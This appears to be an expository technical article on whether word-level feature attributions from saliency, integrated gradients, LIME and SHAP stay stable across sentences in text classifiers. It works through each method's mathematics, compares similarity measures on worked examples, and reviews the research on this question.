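# Stability of word-level feature attributions across contexts in text classifiers

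## What is a word's attribution, and in what senses can it be stable?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's output. For text, an attribution method gives each word in a text a number, its attribution, which represents how much the word contributed to a particular prediction. The best-known methods are saliency, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. People apply them to text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to find out which words led to a decision or to track down errors and biases. A word's attribution is stable if a word that scores high in one sentence also scores high in another. Stability is usually tested on sentiment classification, where the program decides whether a review is positive or negative.

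### From a sentence to a score on each word

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. An encoder, which makes up most of the network, mixes these lists over many layers, so that the numbers for "great" depend on the words around it. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) describes a set-up in which a pooling layer then merges the lists into one, and a small classification head turns the result into a prediction. With two classes, the head's output reduces to a single number, the logit z, and the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 4 gives 0.98. A word that raises the logit from 2 to 4 therefore looks much less important on the probability scale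 than on the logit scale, and papers differ in which scale they use.

Studies in this literature often use the encoders BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a version of the same design that Facebook trained for longer on more text in 2019. Both are far smaller than the language models of 2026. The studies also often use the datasets SST-2, IMDB and Yelp. SST-2 consists of single sentences from movie reviews, each labeled positive or negative, which the benchmark suite GLUE took from the older Stanford Sentiment Treebank (*Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, 2022). IMDB contains whole movie reviews, and Yelp contains customer reviews, typically of restaurants.

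For a complete example, take the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", which Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, use to demonstrate their software library for comparing attribution methods. The classifier is a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. It gives "positive" a probability of 0.92, "neutral" 0.06 and "negative" 0.01. (The paper's prose describes the prediction as negative, but the printed output is plainly positive.) Two of the methods give these scores for the positive class:

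| Token | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The review mocks the film, but the classifier labeled it positive. By SHAP's scores, the error came from the two occurrences of "great". LIME gave "great" a score against the positive label and "nap" a score for it, which is hard to believe. Attanasio and colleagues prefer SHAP here because it scores better on their tests of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the classifier reached its prediction.

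*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as a function from a text of n tokens to n real numbers. This definition does not require any relation between the number a word gets in one text and the number it gets in another.

### From one sentence to the whole classifier

Each column of scores in the table is a local explanation, which gives the attributions of all the words in one input for one prediction. Global importance is a single number meant to measure how much a word influences the classifier's predictions over all inputs. A candidate for this number is easy to compute. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021), for instance, averages each word's scores over a test set and lists the five words with the highest averages and the five with the lowest. Computing such an average does not show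 that it describes anything the classifier does.

In practice, people often skip the averaging. Attanasio and colleagues conclude from the nap sentence that "great" skews the prediction toward positive "regardless of the context and semantics". They may be right about this classifier, but two occurrences of the word in one seven-token text are too little evidence for a claim about all contexts.

*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) shows that attributions in one sentence can be a poor guide to how a classifier scores similar words elsewhere. Its example is an SST-2 sentence that a RoBERTa classifier correctly labels positive. The reviewer calls the plot "shaky" but the script "still memorable for some great one-liners". SHAP gives "memorable" 0.48, "great" 0.37, "for" −0.02, "one-liners" −0.14 and "shaky" −0.39. One might conclude from these scores that the classifier gives high scores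 to strongly positive words and ignores words like "for". Zhou and colleagues tested the first generalization as a rule: any word at least as positive as "memorable", according to the dataset's sentiment ratings, should score 0.48 or more. The rule was right 3.1% of the time. To make it right 90% of the time, they had to lower the threshold to −0.01, which hardly rules anything out. The second generalization held more often, but only 64% of stop words (function words such as "the" and "of") scored between −0.05 and 0.05.

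This rule generalises across words as well as sentences, so context may not be the only reason it fails. In a more relevant test from the same paper, Zhou and colleagues picked a sentence at random, noted the score of each word in it, and predicted that the word would score within 0.03 of that value wherever else it appeared. Averaged over five such picks, the prediction held 41% of the time, but the score of a randomly chosen word would have fallen in the same ranges about 32% of the time.

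Lay readers also infer a model's general behavior from attributions on other kinds of data. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed 107 crowd workers a table of loan applications with SHAP scores and let them work out how the model behaved in general. The workers rated their understanding at 4.75 out of 7. After they tried to answer eight questions about the model's predictions and saw their results, the rating fell to 3.64. They answered 2.66 questions correctly on average, against 1.86 for guessing. The loan model used seven columns, while a text classifier takes in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so there is little reason to expect readers to do better with it.

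Readers can also draw unsupported conclusions from a correct explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people explanations of models simple enough to guarantee that the explanations were accurate. The kinds of explanation that participants understood best were also the kinds from which they drew the most unsupported conclusions, and those who drew them were overconfident. Explicit warnings seem to help. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), an online study with 316 participants, found that people recognised unsupported inferences more often when a chatbot pointed out what the explanation left open and supplied a second explanation to fill the gap. These studies, too, used tabular data.

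### The question in notation

We write a_w(x) for the attribution of word w in sentence x. A positive value means that the word pushed the classifier toward the positive class. Many papers instead score words for whichever class the classifier predicted, so "great" changes sign between a review classified as positive and one classified as negative, even if its effect on the classifier is the same in both. Each occurrence of a repeated word counts separately. If the tokenizer splits a word, a_w(x) is the sum of the pieces' attributions.

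Now collect the n occurrences of w in a dataset. Three quantities summarise its scores:

- the mean, μ_w = (1/n) Σ a_w(x);
- the standard deviation, σ_w = √[(1/n) Σ (a_w(x) − μ_w)²];
- the share of positive signs, π_w, which is the fraction of occurrences with a_w(x) > 0.

Suppose "great" scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 in four sentences. Its mean is 0.25, its standard deviation 0.27 and its share of positive signs 75%. Someone who had seen only the first sentence would think the word twice as important as it is on average, and someone who had seen only the last would think it counts against a film. The step from "this word counted here" to "the model relies on this word" is a step from one value of a_w(x) to μ_w. It is safe only if σ_w is small beside μ_w. (For saliency methods that return the size of an effect without its direction, every score is positive and π_w carries no information.)

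### Four kinds of change

A word's attribution score, a_w(x; f, m, r), depends on the word w, the sentence x, the trained classifier f, the attribution method m and, where the method samples at random, the draw r. "Instability" can refer to a change in the score when any of these changes, and it helps to keep these cases separate.

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
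| Context variation | The sentence in which the word occurs | Classifier and method |
| Failure of rewording stability | A few words of the text, with almost no effect on the prediction | Classifier and method |
| Rerun variation | The method's random draws | Classifier, method and text |
| Retraining variation | The random seed of the training run, and so the classifier | Method, text, training data and network design |

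In a good classifier, a word's attribution should vary with context. The word "great" expresses praise in "a great film" but intensifies the criticism in "a great disappointment", so a faithful method should give it different scores. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) restricts its measure of stability to neighbouring inputs because there is no reason to expect uniform explanations for very distant ones. A large σ_w is therefore not evidence against the method, but it does mean that a single number cannot adequately describe the word's attribution across contexts.

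When two texts have nearly the same meaning and the classifier gives them nearly the same output, very different explanations look like a fault of the attribution method. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, test for this by replacing up to k words with synonyms, keeping the change in output within a threshold τ, and searching for the replacement that most changes the ranking of the words. But Zhou and colleagues point out that if a decision tree first splits on whether some feature exceeds 3, inputs with 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches. Those branches may use quite different features, in which case a correct explanation should differ too. A failure of rewording stability is therefore a reason to suspect the method, but showing that the method is at fault takes further evidence.

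Rerun variation can't be defended in this way. LIME, for example, deletes words at random and records the output, so two runs on the same text use different deletions. The classifier and the text don't change between runs, so any difference in the scores must come from the sampling. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) still mentions LIME's "documented instability across repeated runs" as a known drawback. Rerun variation also inflates measurements of context variation. If the sampling errors average out to zero, the variance of a word's scores across sentences is the variance due to context plus the average variance due to sampling. If a word's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across sentences and 0.12 across reruns on the same sentence, the standard deviation due to context is √(0.04 − 0.0144) = 0.16.

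Retraining variation is the hardest of the four to interpret. Zafar and colleagues train a classifier twice from different random starting values for the layers on top of the encoder, and compare the explanations where the two versions predict the same class. They worry that two users with the same text could be shown different important words because they used different versions. The test is based on implementation invariance, the principle that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions. But the two versions agree only on most test reviews, which is much weaker than agreeing on every input, and attribution methods often run the classifier on altered texts, where the versions may well disagree. Zafar and colleagues also point out that reviews are redundant. If five words praise the film, one version may rely on two of them and another version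 on the other three, and both explanations could be accurate. Retraining variation does, however, undermine any claim that a word matters to the task, or to BERT in general, when the evidence comes from a single training run.

### Measuring similarity

Take an invented four-word review, "great script, shaky plot", and two explanations of it, A and B.

| | great | script | shaky | plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
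| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Spearman rank correlation compares only the words' ranks. With n words and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a word's two ranks. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

From highest to lowest, the order is *great*, *script*, *plot*, *shaky* in A and *script*, *great*, *plot*, *shaky* in B. Two words move by one place each, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

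Top-k overlap compares only the highest-scored words. The Jaccard version divides the number of words that appear in both top sets by the number that appear in either. Zafar and colleagues use the top quarter of the tokens, as does *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), which compares ten versions of BERT that differ only in their random starting weights.

Ignoring sign, the top two words are "great" and "shaky" in A, and "script" and "great" in B. One of the three distinct words appears in both lists, so the overlap is 1/3, or 0.33.

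Cosine similarity compares two explanations as vectors of scores, using the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of corresponding scores, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Doubling every score in one explanation doesn't change the similarity.

> The products sum to 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0 = 0.27, and the lengths are 0.65 and 0.55. The similarity is 0.27/(0.65 × 0.55), or about 0.76.

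So the same pair of explanations looks fairly similar on two measures and fairly dissimilar on the third. Small choices within a measure also matter. Ranking the words by size and ignoring sign lowers the Spearman correlation above from 0.8 to 0.4. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets negative correlations to zero, while Yin and colleagues keep them, so their averages are not comparable. The former paper also takes the top half of the words in each ranking and divides the overlap by the size of that half. Two random rankings would score 0.5 on average on that measure, so a reported 0.6 is only 0.1 above chance.

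All three measures require two explanations whose words match one to one. The words of unrelated sentences don't match this way, so the natural measure of variation across contexts is the standard deviation of a word's attribution divided by the absolute value of its mean, σ_w/|μ_w|.

Scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.16. Scores of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 have the same ratio, although their standard deviation is one tenth as large.

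Dividing the spread of a word's scores by their mean keeps a method from appearing stable just because its scores are small. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) fills templates with adjectives and nouns to make sets of five similar texts, and measures how much each inserted word's score varies within a set. The classifier is an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on Yelp. One of the methods, ABELE, appeared stable on adjectives partly because its scores for them were much smaller to begin with. However, the ratio can become very large when the mean is close to zero. For example, scores of 0.3, −0.3 and 0.03 give a ratio of about 25. When the sign of a word's score depends on the sentence, the share of positive signs is more informative.

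## How do saliency, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP score a word?

Every attribution method explains a single number, F(x), which is the logit or probability of one class when the classifier processes the text x. Saliency and integrated gradients use the network's gradients, while occlusion, LIME and SHAP need only the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text.

| Method | What the score measures | Sign | Unit |
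|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | How fast F can change when the word's embedding moves | No | F per unit of distance between embeddings |
| Gradient × input | Estimated fall in F if the embedding shrank to zero | Yes | F |
| Integrated gradients | The word's share of the change in F as all the embeddings grow from a baseline | Yes | F |
| Occlusion | Fall in F when the word alone disappears | Yes | F |
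| LIME | Average effect of the word's presence in randomly shortened copies | Yes | F |
| SHAP | Average rise in F when the word appears, over all orders of revealing the words | Yes | F |

### Gradient saliency

Nobody can change the word "great" by a tiny amount and watch the output move. The numbers in its embedding, however, can change by any amount, and F has a slope with respect to each of them. If the i-th token has the embedding e_i with D numbers, its gradient is the list of slopes

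g_i = (∂F/∂e_i1, …, ∂F/∂e_iD).

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients of all the tokens. The user must then reduce each token's D slopes to one score. A common choice is the norm, ‖g_i‖ = √(Σ_j g_ij²), which is the fastest rate at which F can change as the embedding moves. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* leaves out the square root, which preserves the ranking of the words but widens the gaps between them. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* adds up the slopes. This sum can be negative, but its sign shows only whether F rises or falls when all D numbers in the embedding increase by the same amount, a change that no rewording produces.

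Gradient × input gives a more useful sign. It multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products, Σ_j e_ij g_ij. The sum is a straight-line estimate of how far F would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) compare methods on one prediction of a sentiment classifier. The mean gradient, two gradient norms, gradient × input and LIME all rated "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient × input showed that it counted against the positive class. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution*, however, squares the products before adding them, so its version of gradient × input is never negative.

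The embedding table has only one entry for "great", so the word's gradient × input score differs between sentences only when the gradient does. The gradient depends on every other word because the method computes it with the whole sentence in the encoder.

Gradient scores also depend on whether the output is a logit or a probability. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. This factor is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and about 0.018 at a logit of 4. A word can therefore have the same logit gradient in two sentences but a probability gradient about 14 times smaller in the sentence the classifier is more confident about. The factor is the same for every word in a sentence and doesn't change their ranking, so examining one text at a time will not reveal the effect.

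### Integrated gradients

The gradient can also be zero where a word matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x does and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although F would drop to 0 if x did. They instead add up the gradients along the path from a baseline to the actual input.

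Let e be the embeddings of the sentence and e′ those of the baseline x′. The score of token i is

IG_i = Σ_j (e_ij − e′_ij) ∫₀¹ ∂F(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂e_ij dα.

At α = 0 the network receives the baseline x′, at α = 1 it receives the sentence x, and in between it receives a blend of the two. The token scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For example, if the logit is 0.2 for the baseline and 3.2 for the sentence, the scores sum to 3.0.

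In practice, software approximates the integral with an average of the gradients at m points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the right total and raising m if they don't. With a baseline of zeros and a single point at the sentence, the formula reduces to gradient × input.

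The user also has to choose the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings, which no real text has. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance. They also want the baseline to carry no signal and F to be near zero there. For a two-class sentiment classifier, these preferences agree on the logit scale, where 0 is neutral, but conflict on the probability scale, where a neutral baseline gives 0.5 and a value near zero is a confident "negative". A row of mask tokens is another possible baseline. The user must also decide whether to blank out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, since they take a share of the total if they change too.

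The other words affect the score along the entire path. The method scales up all the embeddings together, so at α = 0.3 it measures the slope for "great" in a sentence with every word at 30% strength. Text length also affects scores on the probability scale. The total cannot exceed 1, so the average score in a text of n tokens cannot exceed 1/n, which is 0.1 for a ten-token sentence and 0.005 for a 200-token review. Single words can score far above the average, but raw probability scores from SST-2 sentences and IMDB reviews are hardly comparable.

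### Occlusion

Occlusion compares the output with and without the word:

a_i = F(x) − F(x without word i).

Scoring words by removing them one at a time takes one run of the classifier for the full text and one per word. The only real choice is how to remove the word, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem* compares five ways: delete the token, replace it with a mask token, set its embedding to zero, block the network's attention to it, or have a language model fill the gap several times and average the predictions. Deletion shifts the positions of the words that follow, but blocking attention does not. Filling the gap took over ten times as long as the other ways, even with only ten fillings.

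Occlusion removes one word at a time, so it misses redundancy between words. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and either is enough for a positive prediction, removing one doesn't change the prediction, so both words score zero. LIME and SHAP avoid this problem by removing many words at once.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a surrogate model, a simple linear formula, to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does with a text of d distinct words:

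1. It draws a number s between 1 and d, all equally likely, picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each.
2. It runs the classifier on the shortened copy and records the probability y of the class.
3. It gives the copy the weight π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))²/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width.
4. After n such copies, 5,000 by default, it finds the coefficients β that minimise Σ π(y − β₀ − Σ_j β_j z_j)² + λ‖β‖², where the first sum runs over the copies and z_j is 1 if the copy kept word j and 0 if not.

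The coefficient β_j is the word's score. The term λ‖β‖² discourages large coefficients, but it has little effect with thousands of copies and a few dozen words. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to K words, selected before the final fit, so a word can drop out because other words in the text had stronger effects.

The weights are meant to keep the surrogate close to the original text. At the default width, ν = 0.25 (25 in the software), a copy missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. The average copy is missing about half its words, so the "local" neighbourhood includes many fragments that no reviewer would write. The weight also doesn't depend on which words are missing, so a copy without "not" gets the same weight as a copy without "the".

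All of these fragments come from one sentence, so β_j reflects the word's effect alongside random subsets of the other words in that sentence. LIME never tests it with words from outside the sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues say that words important for one prediction may be unimportant for the classifier as a whole, and vice versa.

### What LIME's coefficients converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out LIME's scores mathematically for classifiers that take TF-IDF vectors as input. These vectors have one entry for each word in the vocabulary, which is larger if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the collection. Each vector is then scaled to length 1. The analysis covers LIME's default software except for the step that selects K words.

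As the number of copies grows, the coefficients approach fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. The theorem also gives a number of copies that guarantees the coefficients are close to these values, but this number contains the factor d⁹e^(10/ν²). At the default width, the exponential alone is about 3 × 10⁶⁹, so the guarantee can't help choose a sample size. In experiments, however, 5,000 copies were enough to bring the scores close to the predicted values for Yelp reviews with 29, 35 and 52 distinct words, while with 50 copies the scores varied widely.

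For a wide kernel and a text with many distinct words, the limit is approximately

β_j ≈ 3 × (average F over copies that keep word j − the same average for a typical word).

Simple classifiers then get the following scores. The third row combines two of the paper's formulas.

| Classifier | Score of each relevant word | Score of the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | none is relevant | 0 |
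| Output 1 if one particular word is present | 1 | 0 |
| Output 1 only if p particular words are all present | about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) | of order 1/d |
| Weighted sum of TF-IDF entries, Σ λ_j φ_j | about 1.36 λ_j φ_j | about 0 |

The limit is linear in the classifier, so the explanation of a sum of two classifiers is the sum of their explanations, and a rule can be explained term by term. One of the paper's test cases is a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, the output is the indicator for "food", plus the indicator for the pair, minus the indicator for all three. By the third row of the table, "food" scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" score 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. In a review without "food", the same two words score 0.5 each. Their scores differ by a factor of 2.5 between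 the two reviews, even though the classifier is the same and LIME makes no error in either case.

LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so if a classifier checks only whether the word is present, LIME gives the word the same score whether it occurs once or five times. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) contrasts this with Anchors, a method that looks for a short list of words sufficient for the prediction. The paper applies both methods to a classifier that requires "very" and "good". When "very" occurred five times instead of four, it disappeared from the Anchors explanation.

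In the TF-IDF case both repetition and length count. The entry for word j is φ_j = m_j v_j/√(Σ_k m_k² v_k²), where m is the number of occurrences and v measures rarity. Suppose that all the words are equally rare and that each occurs once. In a text of 25 distinct words, each entry is 1/√25 = 0.2. If one word occurs twice, its entry rises to 2/√28, or 0.38. In a text of 100 distinct words that each occur once, the entries are 0.1, and LIME's scores halve although the classifier's weights λ have not changed. (The factor 1.36 arises because deleting words shortens the vector, and rescaling it to length 1 enlarges the entries that remain.)

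The sign of a word's LIME score can depend on the kernel width. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the score of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. They also could not prove that a word the classifier ignores always scores zero, as an ignored feature does in the version of LIME for tabular data. Lopardo and colleagues later derived formulas for the LIME and gradient scores of a classifier with a single attention layer, but there is no comparable formula for BERT, which has at least twelve.

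### SHAP

SHAP borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members according to what each adds. Here the n words are the members, and the proceeds v(S) are the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are visible. The score of word i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other words. The same number results from a simpler procedure: reveal the words one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when word i appears, and average over all possible orders.

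The factorials give each size of S the same total weight, 1/n. In a ten-word sentence, a tenth of a word's score comes from revealing it alone, and another tenth comes from revealing it last, where the change in output equals its occlusion score. The other eight tenths come from revealing it when one to eight other words are visible. Other words affect the score when they are in S, and a word that reverses the effect of "great" is visible before "great" in half of the orders.

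Exact computation for a text of n words requires 2ⁿ model runs, about a million for 20 words. One approximation averages over a random sample of orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed another, Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear surrogate as LIME does but gives a copy with s visible words the weight (n − 1)/[C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s of the n words. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs on those two texts.

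The user again chooses what replaces a hidden word. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over the possible values of the hidden inputs. The SHAP software uses a cruder method for text, producing a single masked text instead of averaging. According to its documentation, the text masker replaces hidden tokens with a mask token, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none, and can merge a run of masks into one. In practice, a word's SHAP score is therefore relative to a baseline of masks, just as an integrated gradients score can be relative to a baseline of zero embeddings.

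### How the methods are related

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP all fit a linear function to the classifier. They differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit. LIME gives the most weight to copies of the text with few words removed, while Kernel SHAP gives a copy with one word left the same weight as a copy with one word missing. Lundberg and Lee's *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weights strongly affects how credit for non-linear effects is divided. If a classifier outputs 1 only when three words are all present, SHAP gives each word 1/3, while LIME's scores approach 0.3 as its kernel widens, which leaves a tenth of the output unassigned.

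Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even though both satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ the entire score of 1, because x₁ is always the smaller number along the straight path from the baseline to the input. SHAP gives each input 1/2, because F stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from 0 to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

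Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Even if a linear explanation fits the classifier well on one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its largest error is at least the distance between the classifier and the closest linear function. No linear explanation can therefore fit a non-linear classifier everywhere. The theorem doesn't identify the other set, so it doesn't prove that an explanation fails in any particular second sentence.

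### Word pieces, output scales and sample sizes

When a word consists of several tokens, gradient methods produce a separate score for each piece. *Inseq* (2023), which presents a software toolkit for attribution, describes the merging of such scores as fundamental but often overlooked. Researchers do it in at least three ways:

- *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds the pieces' SHAP scores, which preserves completeness.
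- *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) takes their mean.
- *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) takes absolute values before combining scores, so that positive and negative ones cannot cancel out.

If a word's three pieces score 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2, the word scores 0.4 as a sum, 0.13 as a mean and 0.8 as a sum of absolute values.

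With LIME, SHAP and occlusion, the user can instead hide whole words from the start, which can give different scores from adding up the token scores afterwards. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if two words are both intact, and the tokenizer splits one of them in two. SHAP on tokens gives each of the three tokens 1/3, so the split word scores 2/3, whereas SHAP on words gives each word 1/2. Scoring tokens also takes more computation, as *The Query Channel* (2026) points out for a related method called TokenSHAP, because a finer split leaves more combinations to sample. Each additional token doubles the number of combinations.

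Software packages also differ in the output they explain. LIME's original software explains probabilities, while a SHAP tutorial, *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, converts probabilities to logits first. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) made logits and whole words the defaults in *Interpreto*, a library with ten attribution methods. They chose logits because the probabilities of all classes must add up to 1, so a word that only raises the logit for "neutral" also lowers the probability of "positive".

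Sample sizes vary just as widely. The documentation of Interpreto's *LIME* lists a default of 100 altered copies, compared with 5,000 in the original software, and a probability of 0.5 for removing each word. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) uses 1,000 copies for LIME, 100 path points for integrated gradients and 500 runs for Partition SHAP, a variant that saves time by hiding neighbouring tokens in groups. Some packages also let LIME score each occurrence of a word separately. According to the documentation of ELI5, one such package, a surrogate without positions cannot represent a classifier for which a word matters at the beginning of a document but not at the end. A position-dependent surrogate can, but it is noisier and may need more samples. Naming LIME without these settings therefore does not fully describe how the words were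 scored.

### The axioms, and why they allow scores to change

Supporters of integrated gradients and SHAP justify them with axioms, conditions that any reasonable attribution method ought to meet.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness (Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy) | The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) |
| Linearity | The scores for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G |
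| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores |
| Dummy | An input on which F does not depend scores zero |
| Symmetry | Two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores |
| Consistency | If changing the classifier never reduces what an input adds, its score does not fall |

Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that only path methods, which add up slopes along some path from the baseline to the input, always satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and dummy. They prove that integrated gradients, which uses the straight path, is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. If averages over several paths are allowed, Shapley's method also satisfies all five properties. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the user has chosen how to hide a word, Shapley values are the only scores of their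 type that satisfy completeness and consistency and give absent inputs a score of zero.

Implementation invariance is weaker for text than it sounds, because it applies only to classifiers that agree on every input, including the blends of embeddings along the integration path, which correspond to no text. Two classifiers could give the same outputs for every possible text and still get different integrated gradients. SHAP and occlusion with mask tokens avoid this problem because they depend only on outputs for sequences of real tokens.

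None of the six axioms compares a word's scores in two sentences. Completeness, dummy and symmetry concern the inputs of a single text, while linearity, implementation invariance and consistency compare classifiers on the same text. A word's score can therefore change greatly between sentences without violating any of them. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "great" alone, 0 for "hardly" alone and −1 for both together, and ignores all other words. In a sentence without "hardly", "great" scores 1. In a sentence with both, "great" adds 1 if it appears first and subtracts 1 if it appears second, so its SHAP score is 0 and "hardly" gets −1. Since the Shapley values are the only ones that meet Lundberg and Lee's conditions, those conditions require the change from 1 to 0.

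Completeness rules out constant scores for most classifiers. If each word w had the same score c_w in every text, and the baseline always gave the same output b, the output for any text would be b plus the sum of its words' scores. Such a classifier ignores word order and treats "hardly great" as "hardly" plus "great". For any other classifier, a method that satisfies completeness must give some word different scores in different texts. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that common local explanations carry no information about a classifier's decision function unless one assumes that the function is simple or robust.

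## Why does the same word get different scores in different sentences?

Consider a toy classifier that uses only two words, "good" and "not". Its logit is

F = 2·good − 3·not·good,

where each word stands for 1 if it occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't. "Good film" gets a logit of 2, "not good" gets 2 − 3 = −1, and any text without "good" gets 0.

### The score of "good" in "good film" and "not good"

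In "good film", every method gives "good" a score of 2. Deleting the word lowers the output from 2 to 0. The slope of F with respect to "good" is 2 − 3·not. Because "not" is absent, the slope is 2 at the input and along the whole path that integrated gradients follows. For Shapley, adding "good" raises the output by 2 whether it is added before or after "film". A linear fit gives "good" a weight of 2 because the output is 2 for every copy with "good" and 0 for every copy without it.

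In "not good", the methods disagree:

| Method | Calculation for "good" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | F(not good) − F(not) = −1 − 0 | −1 |
| Gradient | 2 − 3·not, with not = 1 | −1 |
| Shapley | Average of 2 ("good" appears first) and −1 ("good" appears second) | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | ∫₀¹ (2 − 3α) dα = 2 − 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unweighted linear fit to all four copies | Average output with "good", (2 − 1)/2, minus average output without it, 0 | 0.5 |

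The classifier is the same for both sentences, and each score is correct by its method's own definition. Deletion and the gradient measure the effect of "good" with "not" fully present, where that effect is negative. The other three methods also count cases in which "not" is absent or only partly present. LIME's score for "good" approaches the same 0.5 when "not good" appears in a long text and the kernel is wide. Under those conditions, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give each word the full value of its own term and half the value of any term it shares with another word, so "good" gets 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5.

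Bordt and von Luxburg prove a general version of this rule for Shapley values in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022). Any function of the words can be written as a sum of terms for single words, pairs, triples and so on, and a word's Shapley value is its own term plus an equal share of every larger term that includes it. The pair term here is −3, so "good" gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and "not" gets −1.5. A word's Shapley value therefore depends on its neighbours only through the classifier's terms that include both.

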